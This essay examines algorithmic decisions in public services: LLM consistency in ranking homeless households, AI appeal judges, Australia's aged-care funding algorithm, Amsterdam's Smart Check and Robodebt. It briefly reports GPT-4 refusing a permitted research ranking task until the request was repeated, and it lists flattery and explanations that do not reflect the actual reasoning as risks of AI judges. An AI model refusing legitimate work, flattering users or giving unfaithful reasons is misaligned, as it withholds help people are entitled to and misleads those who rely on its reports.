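Real raters disagree about aims. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 458 online workers chose which of two homeless households should get longer-term supported housing. Some favoured the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again, and others favoured the one at lower risk, which was more likely to do well. Asking workers to predict the outcomes first could move about a third of them from favouring the higher-risk household to favouring the lower-risk one. A reward model trained on these choices would depend on who the workers were and what they had been doing just before they chose.

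### Marking schemes

Developers can make the standard more explicit with a rubric, a list of criteria like an examiner's marking scheme. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sets out the idea for training. In its simplest form, the reward for an answer $\hat{y}$ to a request $x$ is a weighted average:

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. A task with a known right answer is the special case with a single criterion, that the answer matches the known one.

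A rubric is more flexible than a form because it can be specific to one request. A rubric for Mrs Pryce could reward a plan for what happens after her neighbour moves. Somebody still has to supply the criteria. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) get them from subject-matter experts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called QuRL that gathers criteria for each question from the web. The survey also cites a finding that training on a mixture of checkable answers and rubrics worked better than training on either alone.

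As with the day-centre place, whoever sets the weights in a rubric can decide which plan comes first. But one advantage of a rubric over a set of ratings is that Mrs Pryce's daughter could read it and object.

### Where there is an answer key

Language models have improved fastest where software can check their answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how developers train models on mathematics and programming by comparing answers with a known result or running tests on the code. It notes that this method depends on a verifiable right answer.

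Such progress can come quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Later models have done much better.

Nobody can draw the same curve for care plans, because they have no answer key. Researchers instead check whether a model's judgements are consistent, and whether they match official scoring rules and the judgements of people who do the job. Most published tests use older models, which may explain part of the contrast with mathematics.

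### Ranking homeless households

Pokharel and colleagues made all three comparisons with records from St Louis, Missouri. American homelessness services generally give priority to the most vulnerable households. They measure vulnerability with questionnaires that convert answers into points, and caseworkers then add their own judgement.

The researchers first gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same ten pairs of households that the online workers had seen. Each model judged each pair ten times, choosing one household for supported housing and the other for an emergency shelter. GPT-4 at first refused, replying that it was not qualified, but the researchers repeated the request until it chose.

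When the models saw only the household data, they usually made the same choice each time they saw a given pair, but they followed no single principle across pairs. The online workers had done much the same. When the models saw only predictions of each household's risk, every model became consistent, and all except GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the household with the lower risk, which is the opposite of the services' own priority. The instructions mentioned household need but did not tell the models to put the most vulnerable first, so a clearer instruction might have changed the result.

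In the second test, two models ranked real applicants from 2021 to 2024 by vulnerability, using their full questionnaire answers. The models compared a random 40 per cent of all possible pairs, and the researchers turned the results into one list. They then repeated the procedure. Each single adult appeared in about 130 comparisons per run, so a model with a stable standard should have produced two similar lists.

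The first two rows of results show the correlation between the two lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last two rows show how well each ranking predicted who received intensive housing help, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 325 | 698 | 561 |
| Llama 3 8B, first list against second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
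| DeepSeek 7B, first list against second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Official questionnaire score, predicting help | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| The models' lists, predicting help | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.51–0.54 |

The models' lists also barely correlated with the official rankings, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. The answers that influenced the lists changed from run to run. Living in a car, for example, moved families in opposite directions on Llama's first and second lists. Questions that people had left blank sometimes strongly influenced the lists.

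Disagreement with the official scores does not prove that the models were wrong. Critics say the main questionnaire is biased and oversimplifies people's needs, and it barely predicted caseworkers' decisions about families and young people. Those decisions also depended on what housing was available that week. Disagreement between two runs of the same model is a clearer fault, because it is noise in Kahneman's sense and can be detected without knowing the right ranking.

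But these were weak models. The applicants' records were confidential, so the researchers used only models small enough to run on their own computers. Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B are tiny by 2026 standards, and nobody had adapted them to the task. The results are a good reason not to let a small, unadapted model rank applicants, but we can't infer much from them about how consistent the best current models would be.

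### A model as an appeal judge

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

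The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the reverse pattern. Law students in the same experiment behaved much like the model. Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* reported that the model followed precedent in more than 90 per cent of cases and the students in 85 per cent. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by rewording their instructions, but failed.

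The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a further experiment, which Posner described in April 2026. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes about the facts or the law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. The report does not name the models, so it is unclear whether they were newer than GPT-4o.

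These results weaken the idea that inconsistency is built into language models. But both experiments varied something that legal rules could settle, which is where one would expect a model to do well. The experiments cannot show whether it is right to ignore sympathy, and Posner asked in his lecture whether anyone would want law students as judges. GPT-4o was the better judge if the human judges let an irrelevant fact distract them, but the worse one if they saw a reason for mercy that the precedent had not allowed for. In their introduction, Posner and Saran conclude that the question may depend less on progress in AI than on disputes about law that scholars have failed to resolve for centuries.

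Ordinary cases can raise the same difficulty. One federal appeals judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, in reply to scholars and judges who recommend the practice. Coan and Surden (2025) link the apparent neutrality of a model's legal analysis to a hope, dating back at least to Jeremy Bentham, that law could be made so precise that judges' own views would not affect their decisions.

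Wording can also affect a model's judgements, although the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o kept to precedent however Posner and Saran phrased their instructions. Pokharel and colleagues cite work by Hosseini and Khanna in which models divided goods differently depending on how the request was phrased and what character they were told to play. A plausible explanation is that precedent gives a model firmer guidance than a bare request to be fair, but neither study tested this.

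### What better models could fix

A better model would probably miss fewer facts. It could connect the missed tablets on one page of Mrs Pryce's file with the dizziness on another, and flag the question of who will notice a fall once the neighbour has gone. But it would still have no information about the sister if Mrs Pryce never mentioned her and no assessor recorded her.

Better models may also be more consistent. A council could check this by submitting the same file twenty times, then submitting versions with the notes reworded but the facts unchanged, and seeing how much the recommended hours vary. The rewording test matters more, because developers can often make a model repeat its answer by fixing the random choices it makes when it writes, which doesn't make the answer any better justified.

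Neither improvement would settle whether housing should go to the household in most danger or the one most likely to do well. A capable model could follow an instruction to prioritise either one. Without an instruction, it will still make a choice, which will depend on its training text, its raters and the wording of the request. Greater consistency could make the missing instruction harder to notice, because a model that always favours the same kind of household appears to be applying a policy that somebody adopted.

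### Not knowing what would be better

Cox (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that simply telling the model what the council wants may be a mistake, even when only one person has to decide. Her concern is "normative uncertainty", which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. An assessor could know every fact about Mrs Pryce, answer to nobody else, and still not know how much privacy to trade for safety. This differs from a disagreement between two assessors and from the trouble engineers have in turning a known aim into instructions.

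Defenders of automation often say that objections about bias or dignity show only that people are owed a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Cox replies that this helps little when nobody is sure what "better" means. The usual remedy is to pick the most plausible rule and build the system around it. She gives two reasons why this is irrational, and both also apply to home care.

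Suppose the council thinks it 51 per cent likely that its duty to Mrs Pryce allows either plan A or plan B, and 49 per cent likely that only plan B is acceptable. A system built on the more likely view might choose plan A, even though plan B is acceptable under both views.

The other reason is that some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose the council is 90 per cent confident in a view on which an extra evening visit would be a small waste, and 10 per cent confident in a view on which leaving it out would be a serious wrong. A system built on the first view never adds the visit. If the small waste counts as 1 and the serious wrong as 50, the expected loss is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ from adding the visit and $0.1 \times 50 = 5$ from leaving it out. The council should add the visit, even though it thinks the visit is probably unnecessary.

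Cox warns that this sum often cannot be calculated, because rival views about what people are owed may put mistakes on different scales, or on none. She says that nobody has a general solution, so her argument is stronger against confident automation than for any particular alternative.

She also doesn't think it gives people an automatic advantage. Human judges can explain their decisions, which is why many critics prefer them, but their explanations may not describe how they decided. An official who adds the visit as a precaution, for example, may justify it in her letter as if she were sure it was needed. Posner raises a similar doubt about AI judges, whose written reasons may not be what produced the result.

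Cox prefers to ask how many cases to settle at once, which she calls the "scope of choice". A driver needs a general rule against swerving for squirrels because there is no time to think when one appears, even though the rule works badly for kangaroos. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, so they have a reason to decide them one at a time. Home care looks more like the courts, since a council has weeks to consider an application and can wait to see what is unusual about it.

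A language model doesn't have to impose one rule on every case. Cox points to research on machines that treat a person's aims as uncertain and ask questions before acting. She also suggests that judges could use language models to test their reasoning. Assessors might ask a model to find an earlier case in which they gave privacy more weight than they are giving it now, and then decide whether the difference was justified. The dangers Cox lists include flattery that makes people overconfident, loss of skill, and that using the models may waste more time than it saves.

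### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had a deeper objection to handing over such decisions. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished "reckoning", the calculation and pattern-finding that computers do so well, from "judgment", deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and is accountable to the world itself rather than to a representation of it. Mrs Pryce's file may record that she manages perfectly well. Someone exercising judgement in Smith's sense cares whether that is true, and would treat any mismatch with the file as a reason to think again. Smith did not rule out that a machine could ever judge in this way, but he thought neither the methods of the time nor their proposed successors would achieve it.

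In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that an AI judge would be undesirable however good the technology becomes. His reason is that even if a system accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations with such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

The obvious reply is that behaviour is what matters. Mrs Pryce needs someone or something to notice that her answers don't fit her bruises. If a model notices and asks about the bruises, while a tired assessor copies "manages well" into the next box, the model has served her better, whatever it lacks internally. Many human officials also fail to meet the standard in Smith's definition when they are busy.

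This reply is convincing where people can test the model's behaviour. A council could plant contradictions in a set of invented files and count how many the model catches and how many its staff catch. The reply is less convincing for cases unlike any in the test, where Smith would say that only someone who cares about the person will keep looking. Smith's claim is also a prediction about behaviour, and better models may prove it wrong.

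Copying good judges also fails to settle a case when the judges disagree. If twelve good assessors would give Mrs Pryce more visits and eight would leave her in peace, a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would predict that split, and the council would still have to choose between the two options.

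## Three systems in public use and what went wrong

Australia uses software to decide how much home care an older person gets. Amsterdam built a system to flag doubtful welfare applications and abandoned it after a trial. An earlier Australian scheme, Robodebt, used a simple calculation to claim money back from people on benefits, and the government later conceded that this was unlawful. The three systems went wrong for different reasons, and a vague aim was not always one of them.

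### From answers to a funding level

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening. Since November 2025, officials have used a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide who gets this help, how much money they receive and how urgently they need it.

An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and enters the answers. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work* lists 13 sections of questions on subjects such as health, social supports and the home, and 11 established health tests, which cover memory, mobility, continence and depression, among other things. The department's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User guide* (2026) also lists a preliminary stage, which covers the reason for the assessment and the applicant's existing services, wellbeing and safety.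 The form is much fuller than the one Mrs Pryce's council uses, but it still leaves a good deal to the assessor, who has to decide what to enter for a woman with bruises who says she manages perfectly well.

One algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, and another sets the applicant's priority in the queue. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding calculation:

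- what the person can do for herself
- how well her needs are already being met
- "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and similar help.

If Mrs Pryce lived in Melbourne, her trouble with buttons and tins would belong in the first layer. The shopping her daughter does for her would probably count in the second, as a need that somebody already meets, and her falls might be a compounding factor. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers. The third is a set of regression equations that give each factor a weight, and an official noted in an email of October 2025 that the Rules leave these equations out. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026.

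The result is one of eight levels, each with a quarterly budget, as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) explains. The lowest level is worth A\$10,731 a year and the highest A\$78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. An error of one level raises or lowers a person's budget by between A\$5,300 and A\$20,000 a year.

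### Experts' estimates as the target

The Hindustan Times article argues that the ideal way to build such a tool would be to assess a large number of people, see what care they needed, and then check whether the care they received led to good results. It found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts reportedly looked at assessment answers and scored how much support each person would need.

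Those scores then serve as a proxy for need. An expert can recommend help that no local agency has the staff to provide, which gives the scores one advantage over the past hours of care that Mrs Pryce's council considered. But like those hours, the scores cannot measure how much care people need.

The article also warns that each of the 11 health tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If each test were right for about 95 per cent of people and the errors were independent, only about 57 per cent ($0.95^{11}$) of people who took all 11 would get a correct result on every test. This figure exaggerates the problem, since many errors would not change anyone's funding level and few people take every test.

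In 2023 the department tried out the questions on older Australians for three months and collected 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data and found that fewer than 3 per cent of participants had taken the two incontinence scales or the depression scale. That is at most 660 people for each scale, so few that quite different weights for depression might fit the data about equally well. The department has since drawn on more than 200,000 further assessments, which may have solved this problem.

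Taylor Fry considered the trial data mainly as the basis for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It advised running such systems for a period without letting them affect funding, and did not examine whether this system was good enough to replace the human decision-maker. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told the press she felt "fury" that it had been turned into a prescriptive algorithm.

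### An override button that assessors may not use

Under early official guidance, assessors would be able to override the algorithm, Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The department withdrew that option just before the new system started. Under a revised manual, due out on 31 October 2025, assessors could depart from the result only to recommend a short-term programme or residential care. If the software gave someone level 5 for continuing help at home, the assessor had to accept it.

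Officials attributed the restriction to the Rules, which they said prescribed the criteria for each level so exactly that nobody could lawfully approve a different level. The software itself still had an override function, which prompted the assessor for a reason, and the department planned to monitor who used it. An assessor who thought the result was wrong could correct a factual error, and the applicant had 28 days to ask for a review.

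The government defends this arrangement as consistent. Money for aged care is limited, and the department wants people with similar needs to get similar funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. The evidence on human judgement partly supports this argument. If assessors vary as much as the insurance underwriters in Kahneman's audit did, letting each of them set the funding level would again make a person's funding depend on who assessed them.

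But a fixed formula makes decisions consistent only if assessors enter consistent answers. Two assessors who interpret Mrs Pryce's reassurances differently will enter different answers, and the algorithm can then produce different results for the same woman. The department told assessors that their clinical judgement remained essential when filling in the form. It moved their discretion, their authority to decide by judgement, from the result to the inputs, where disagreement is harder to see.

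In 2026 the government added a route for complex cases, under which assessors can revise what they entered and run the algorithm again. Officials who approve the funding see both the original and new results, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Revising the answers helps if the assessor left something out. It is riskier if the answers were right but the level was wrong, because the assessor can then get the right level only by making the answers less accurate. Anyone who later used those records to improve the algorithm would be relying on the inaccurate answers.

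### What the reviews can show

Between November 2025 and early June 2026, 989 people asked the department to review a decision, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. Liao gives these outcomes for the 606 requests that the department had finalised:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
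| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

Reviewers affirmed or changed the decision in 224 cases, and changed it in 59 per cent of them. This high rate is not the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review usually have some reason to think the decision was wrong, and the figures do not separate mistyped answers from a bad formula. The small number of requests also does not show that everyone else got the right level, because applicants often do not know how the software reached their result and so may not know that they have anything to challenge.

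### The Ombudsman and the Senate

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal departments, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026). Public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results, and he called the tool a "technological black box".

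An official had written the year before that the model was not a black box and that outside experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, because a regression equation is simple enough for a statistician to check, but only if the department releases it. Anderson welcomed the October publication but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce people's results.

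He also disputed the department's account of its testing. The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 later ones, but officials had acknowledged at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before it was introduced, according to Liao. Anderson explained that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A trial of the questions can show whether assessors can answer them, but not what happens to applicants when the answers determine their funding.

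Orange City Life, an Australian news outlet, reported that Anderson thought many of the algorithm's outcomes were inappropriate. His investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often people got a wrong one. His findings concerned the law, the explanations and the supervision. He doubted that the department had understood the legal framework it created, and one of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that officials could substitute their own decision when the result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

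A Senate committee reached a similar view a month later. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The committee also wanted the government to review what older people pay towards their services, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Senators argued that the algorithms often underestimate need. The Hindustan Times article states more cautiously that funding "may be systematically lower" than experts would set. The department could test this fairly cheaply by asking several experts to assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the software's result, then comparing their assessments with the software's.

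The government has noted the Ombudsman's recommendation on overrides but has not adopted it. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027. There is separate evidence on how well people correct such systems when they have the power to.

### Harms that a better algorithm would not cure

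Some of the complaints do stem from the difficulty of listing the relevant facts and weighing them. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were. Someone in the early stages may still manage at home today and need help with everything within months. The French outlet SocialMag describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological illness, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The algorithm may have had no input for the speed of her decline, or may have given that input too little weight. The separate route fixes the problem for one diagnosis, but not for other fast-moving illnesses unless someone adds them.

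The long queues have other causes. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the national audit office (ANAO), records that in October 2025, before the algorithm's results became binding, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. By the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help that officials had approved for them. HeadTopics reports that more than 6,400 had died while waiting for funding. Over the last financial year the government spent A\$1.4 billion less than planned, which the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed on a shortage of capacity among providers. A perfect priority score would put the right people at the front of this queue, but others would then wait longer.

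The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) likewise lists flaws in the tool alongside waiting times, rising prices and the structure of people's contributions. An applicant who gets the right level still goes without care if she can't afford her share of the bill.

Poor management also affected what went into the software. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two experienced former assessors said they had left because of corner-cutting, inadequate training and unrealistic workloads. Two people cannot represent a national workforce, but the Ombudsman found related faults. The department had not enforced its contractors' quality-control duties or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls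 elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. An assessor on the telephone also cannot watch Mrs Pryce try to do up a button, and no formula can recover the missing information.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam took far more care before letting software affect anyone. Journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in June 2025. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out the welfare applications that deserved an investigation, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more of the errors and fraud. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because in the country's childcare benefits scandal the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from migrant families.

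The developers chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, an explainable boosting machine. In its basic form it gives each input $x_j$ its own curve $f_j$ and adds the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

An official could therefore see how much a person's assets, or the number of addresses on file, had raised or lowered her score. The model used 15 inputs. The city left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a lot about someone's background.

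Even with these facts left out, the model wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others in early tests. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. The table shows how a standard version of reweighting works, using invented numbers for 100 past investigations.

| Past investigations | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
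|---|---|---|---|
| Migrant background, problem found | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Migrant background, no problem | 10 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Other applicants, problem found | 30 | 1.2 | 36 |
| Other applicants, no problem | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |

In the unweighted training data, investigators had found a problem with 75 per cent of the migrants and 50 per cent of the others. Weighting makes the figure 60 per cent for both groups, so the model is less likely to use an input merely because it is more common among migrants. But it equalises the rates only in the training data and cannot guarantee the same balance among next year's applicants.

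Reweighting seemed to work in Amsterdam's tests, and in 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications. The model flagged more people than the existing process and was no better at finding the applications worth investigating. Its bias had also shifted, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city ended the project.

### Which kind of fairness

Amsterdam had wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. This is a reasonable aim, but it competes with others. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 how three common measures depend on one another. Let $p$ be the share of a group with a real problem, $v$ the share of flagged people who have one, and $m$ the share of real problems that the model misses. The share of innocent people whom the model flags is then

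$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

Suppose that 20 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another have made a serious error in their applications. If the model finds 60 per cent of the errors in each group, and half the people it flags in each group are innocent, it will flag 15 per cent of the innocent people in the first group and about 7 per cent in the second. The city can make these two figures equal, but then either the share of flagged people who are innocent will differ between the groups, or the model will miss a larger share of the errors in one group than in the other. The city could avoid this choice only if the model were perfect or the groups had the same error rate.

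This part of the problem was a conflict between aims that could not be measured on a common scale, as with safety and isolation at the day centre. Officials had to decide which inequality to accept. An advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates objected to the city scoring applicants for suspicion at all, so a better fairness measure could not have answered their objection.

The target variable was also weak, because the records covered only people whom earlier staff had thought suspicious enough to investigate. The bail data had the same kind of gap. Fifteen facts about an applicant may also reveal little about whether her form is correct.

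None of this explains why the bias changed direction in the pilot. Chance may have played a part, since a short trial wrongly flags few people in each group. D'Amour and colleagues also found that models with equal test scores can behave differently on new cases. Amsterdam could at least see that the model had failed, because every investigation eventually produced a finding to compare with the flag. An Australian official who gives someone level 4 gets no such finding. Amsterdam's decision to stop shows only that this model was not a worthwhile improvement, not that the city's caseworkers were fair.

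### Robodebt's exact mistake

Robodebt had a clear aim. The Australian government used it from 2015 to 2019 to look for people who had received more in benefits than the law allowed. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the scheme divided a year's earnings by 26 and treated the average as what the person had earned every fortnight.

An invented benefit shows the error. Suppose it pays \$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above \$200. For earnings of $y$, the payment is

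$$b(y) = \max\big(0,\ 600 - 0.5\max(0,\ y - 200)\big)$$

A woman earns \$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and correctly receives \$600 in benefits in each of the other 13 fortnights, or \$7,800 in all. Her annual earnings are \$26,000, an average of \$1,000 a fortnight. Based on that average, she would have been entitled to only \$200 each time, or \$2,600 in all, so the calculation produces a debt of \$5,200 that she does not owe.

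Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it fails for people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work, which people on unemployment benefit are very likely to have. The Universal Credit problem came from a similar assumption by officials, that a one-month window would contain one month's wages.

This was still a well-specified problem. The law defined the correct payment, and anybody with the person's payslips could work it out. Annual income was a bad proxy, but it replaced a number that employers had recorded and that could be used without settling any dispute about values.

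The worst decisions were legal and managerial. Staff had previously asked employers about discrepancies. Robodebt instead asked the person to explain them, sometimes for wages from years earlier, and used the average if she didn't reply or couldn't find her payslips. The royal commission's 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts based on averaging would not comply with the law. Ministers had also counted on large savings in the budget, which gave officials a reason not to examine the method closely. In 2021, a Federal Court judge who approved a settlement put the unlawful claims at about A\$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people.

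Australian politicians and Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, have criticised the Integrated Assessment Tool by comparing it to Robodebt. The comparison is fair as a complaint about secrecy and about officials who cannot correct a result they believe is wrong. The Robodebt royal commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the business rules and algorithms behind them and offer a clear route to review. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The Ombudsman found that the aged care department had met neither recommendation.

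The comparison is misleading because the two systems err in different ways. Robodebt broke the law, and an official who applied the law correctly would have cancelled the debt. The aged care Rules require an assessor to approve the level the algorithm produces, even when she thinks it is wrong. A court could tell Robodebt's victims exactly what they owed. If Mrs Pryce lived in Melbourne and appealed against level 4, a reviewer could check whether the assessor had entered the right answers, but there would be no record like a payslip to show whether Mrs Pryce should have had level 5.

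## Whether human review repairs the system

Australia's Ombudsman and a Senate committee want officials to be able to overrule the aged care software. Many governments already rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. Another 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green argues that these policies have little evidence to support them, because most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

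### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the council's software recommends four hours a week for Mrs Pryce, and an officer has to approve the figure. If the officer sees only the answers on the form, she can check for typing errors but cannot find out about the neighbour. She needs information that the software lacked, which usually means talking to Mrs Pryce or to the assessor who met her. This takes time, and an officer with 90 files to approve in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has five minutes for each. She also needs the authority to change the result, which Australia's assessors lack, and she needs to learn how her earlier changes turned out so that she can tell which of her hunches were right.

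A reviewer without these things will often accept the output. Psychologists call this automation bias, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the software raised no alarm, as pilots can when they rely on cockpit warnings instead of checking for themselves. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The officer would make one if she cut Mrs Pryce's morning visit because the form listed a daughter nearby, even though the notes said the daughter was ill. Earlier studies found that automation bias gets worse under time pressure and on complicated tasks, and weakens when people expect to answer for their decisions.

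People can also trust software too little. People with algorithm aversion stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. A council therefore can't judge its reviewers by how often they override the software. An override rate of 5 per cent could mean that the software is good or that the reviewers aren't reading the files.

### A fault in Allegheny County

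Staff at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts from public records whether a child will enter foster care or whether someone will report the family again. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20. If the foster care score is 18 or more, staff must investigate unless a supervisor approves not doing so.

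For more than a year, a fault in the database queries returned zeros for facts that were on record, so the tool miscalculated some families' risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff had seen for 11,802 reports with the scores the tool should have shown.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30 per cent of the others. These seem to have been good choices, because the agency later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases.

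Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those marked only because of the fault. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway because of what the caller had said.

These figures do not prove that anyone spotted a wrong score, because staff who relied mainly on the call and the family's records would have produced much the same pattern. But staff did not ignore the tool. Among families whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the tool came into use.

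De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. They do not know whether later recruits would do as well. The fault also involved facts that staff could look up. If a model predicts the wrong thing, as the hospital software did when it predicted costs, its inputs may all be correct, and a reviewer will then find no discrepancy in the file.

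### Racial gaps and selective overriding

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the Allegheny staff's decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every family with a score of 15 or more and no others. After the county supplied better data, an *Extended Analysis* of the paper (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) corrected the figures. The table shows the percentage of reported children whose families the county investigated, or would have investigated under the rule.

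| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |
| The score alone | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |

Staff kept the gap much smaller than the score alone would have made it. But the gap was about the same before the tool arrived, so human review mainly prevented a new disparity rather than removing an old one. The cut-off of 15 produces an unusually large gap, although in the original data the staff's gap was smaller than the score's at every cut-off the researchers tried. A smaller gap is not necessarily better, since Cheng and colleagues accept that a real difference in risk could justify some of the gap.

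The researchers also watched and interviewed 13 staff members, who looked at the whole report and allowed for the tool's limitations. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, one worker sets aside a prison record from ten years earlier because it has "nothing to do with what's going on today". Decisions like this could narrow the racial gap even if no one intended it.

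It is unclear whether the staff's decisions were more accurate than the score alone. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the family again within two months. In the first dataset, the score alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4 per cent and staff for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy. They also point out that this measure assesses staff on predicting foster care, which staff were not trying to do.

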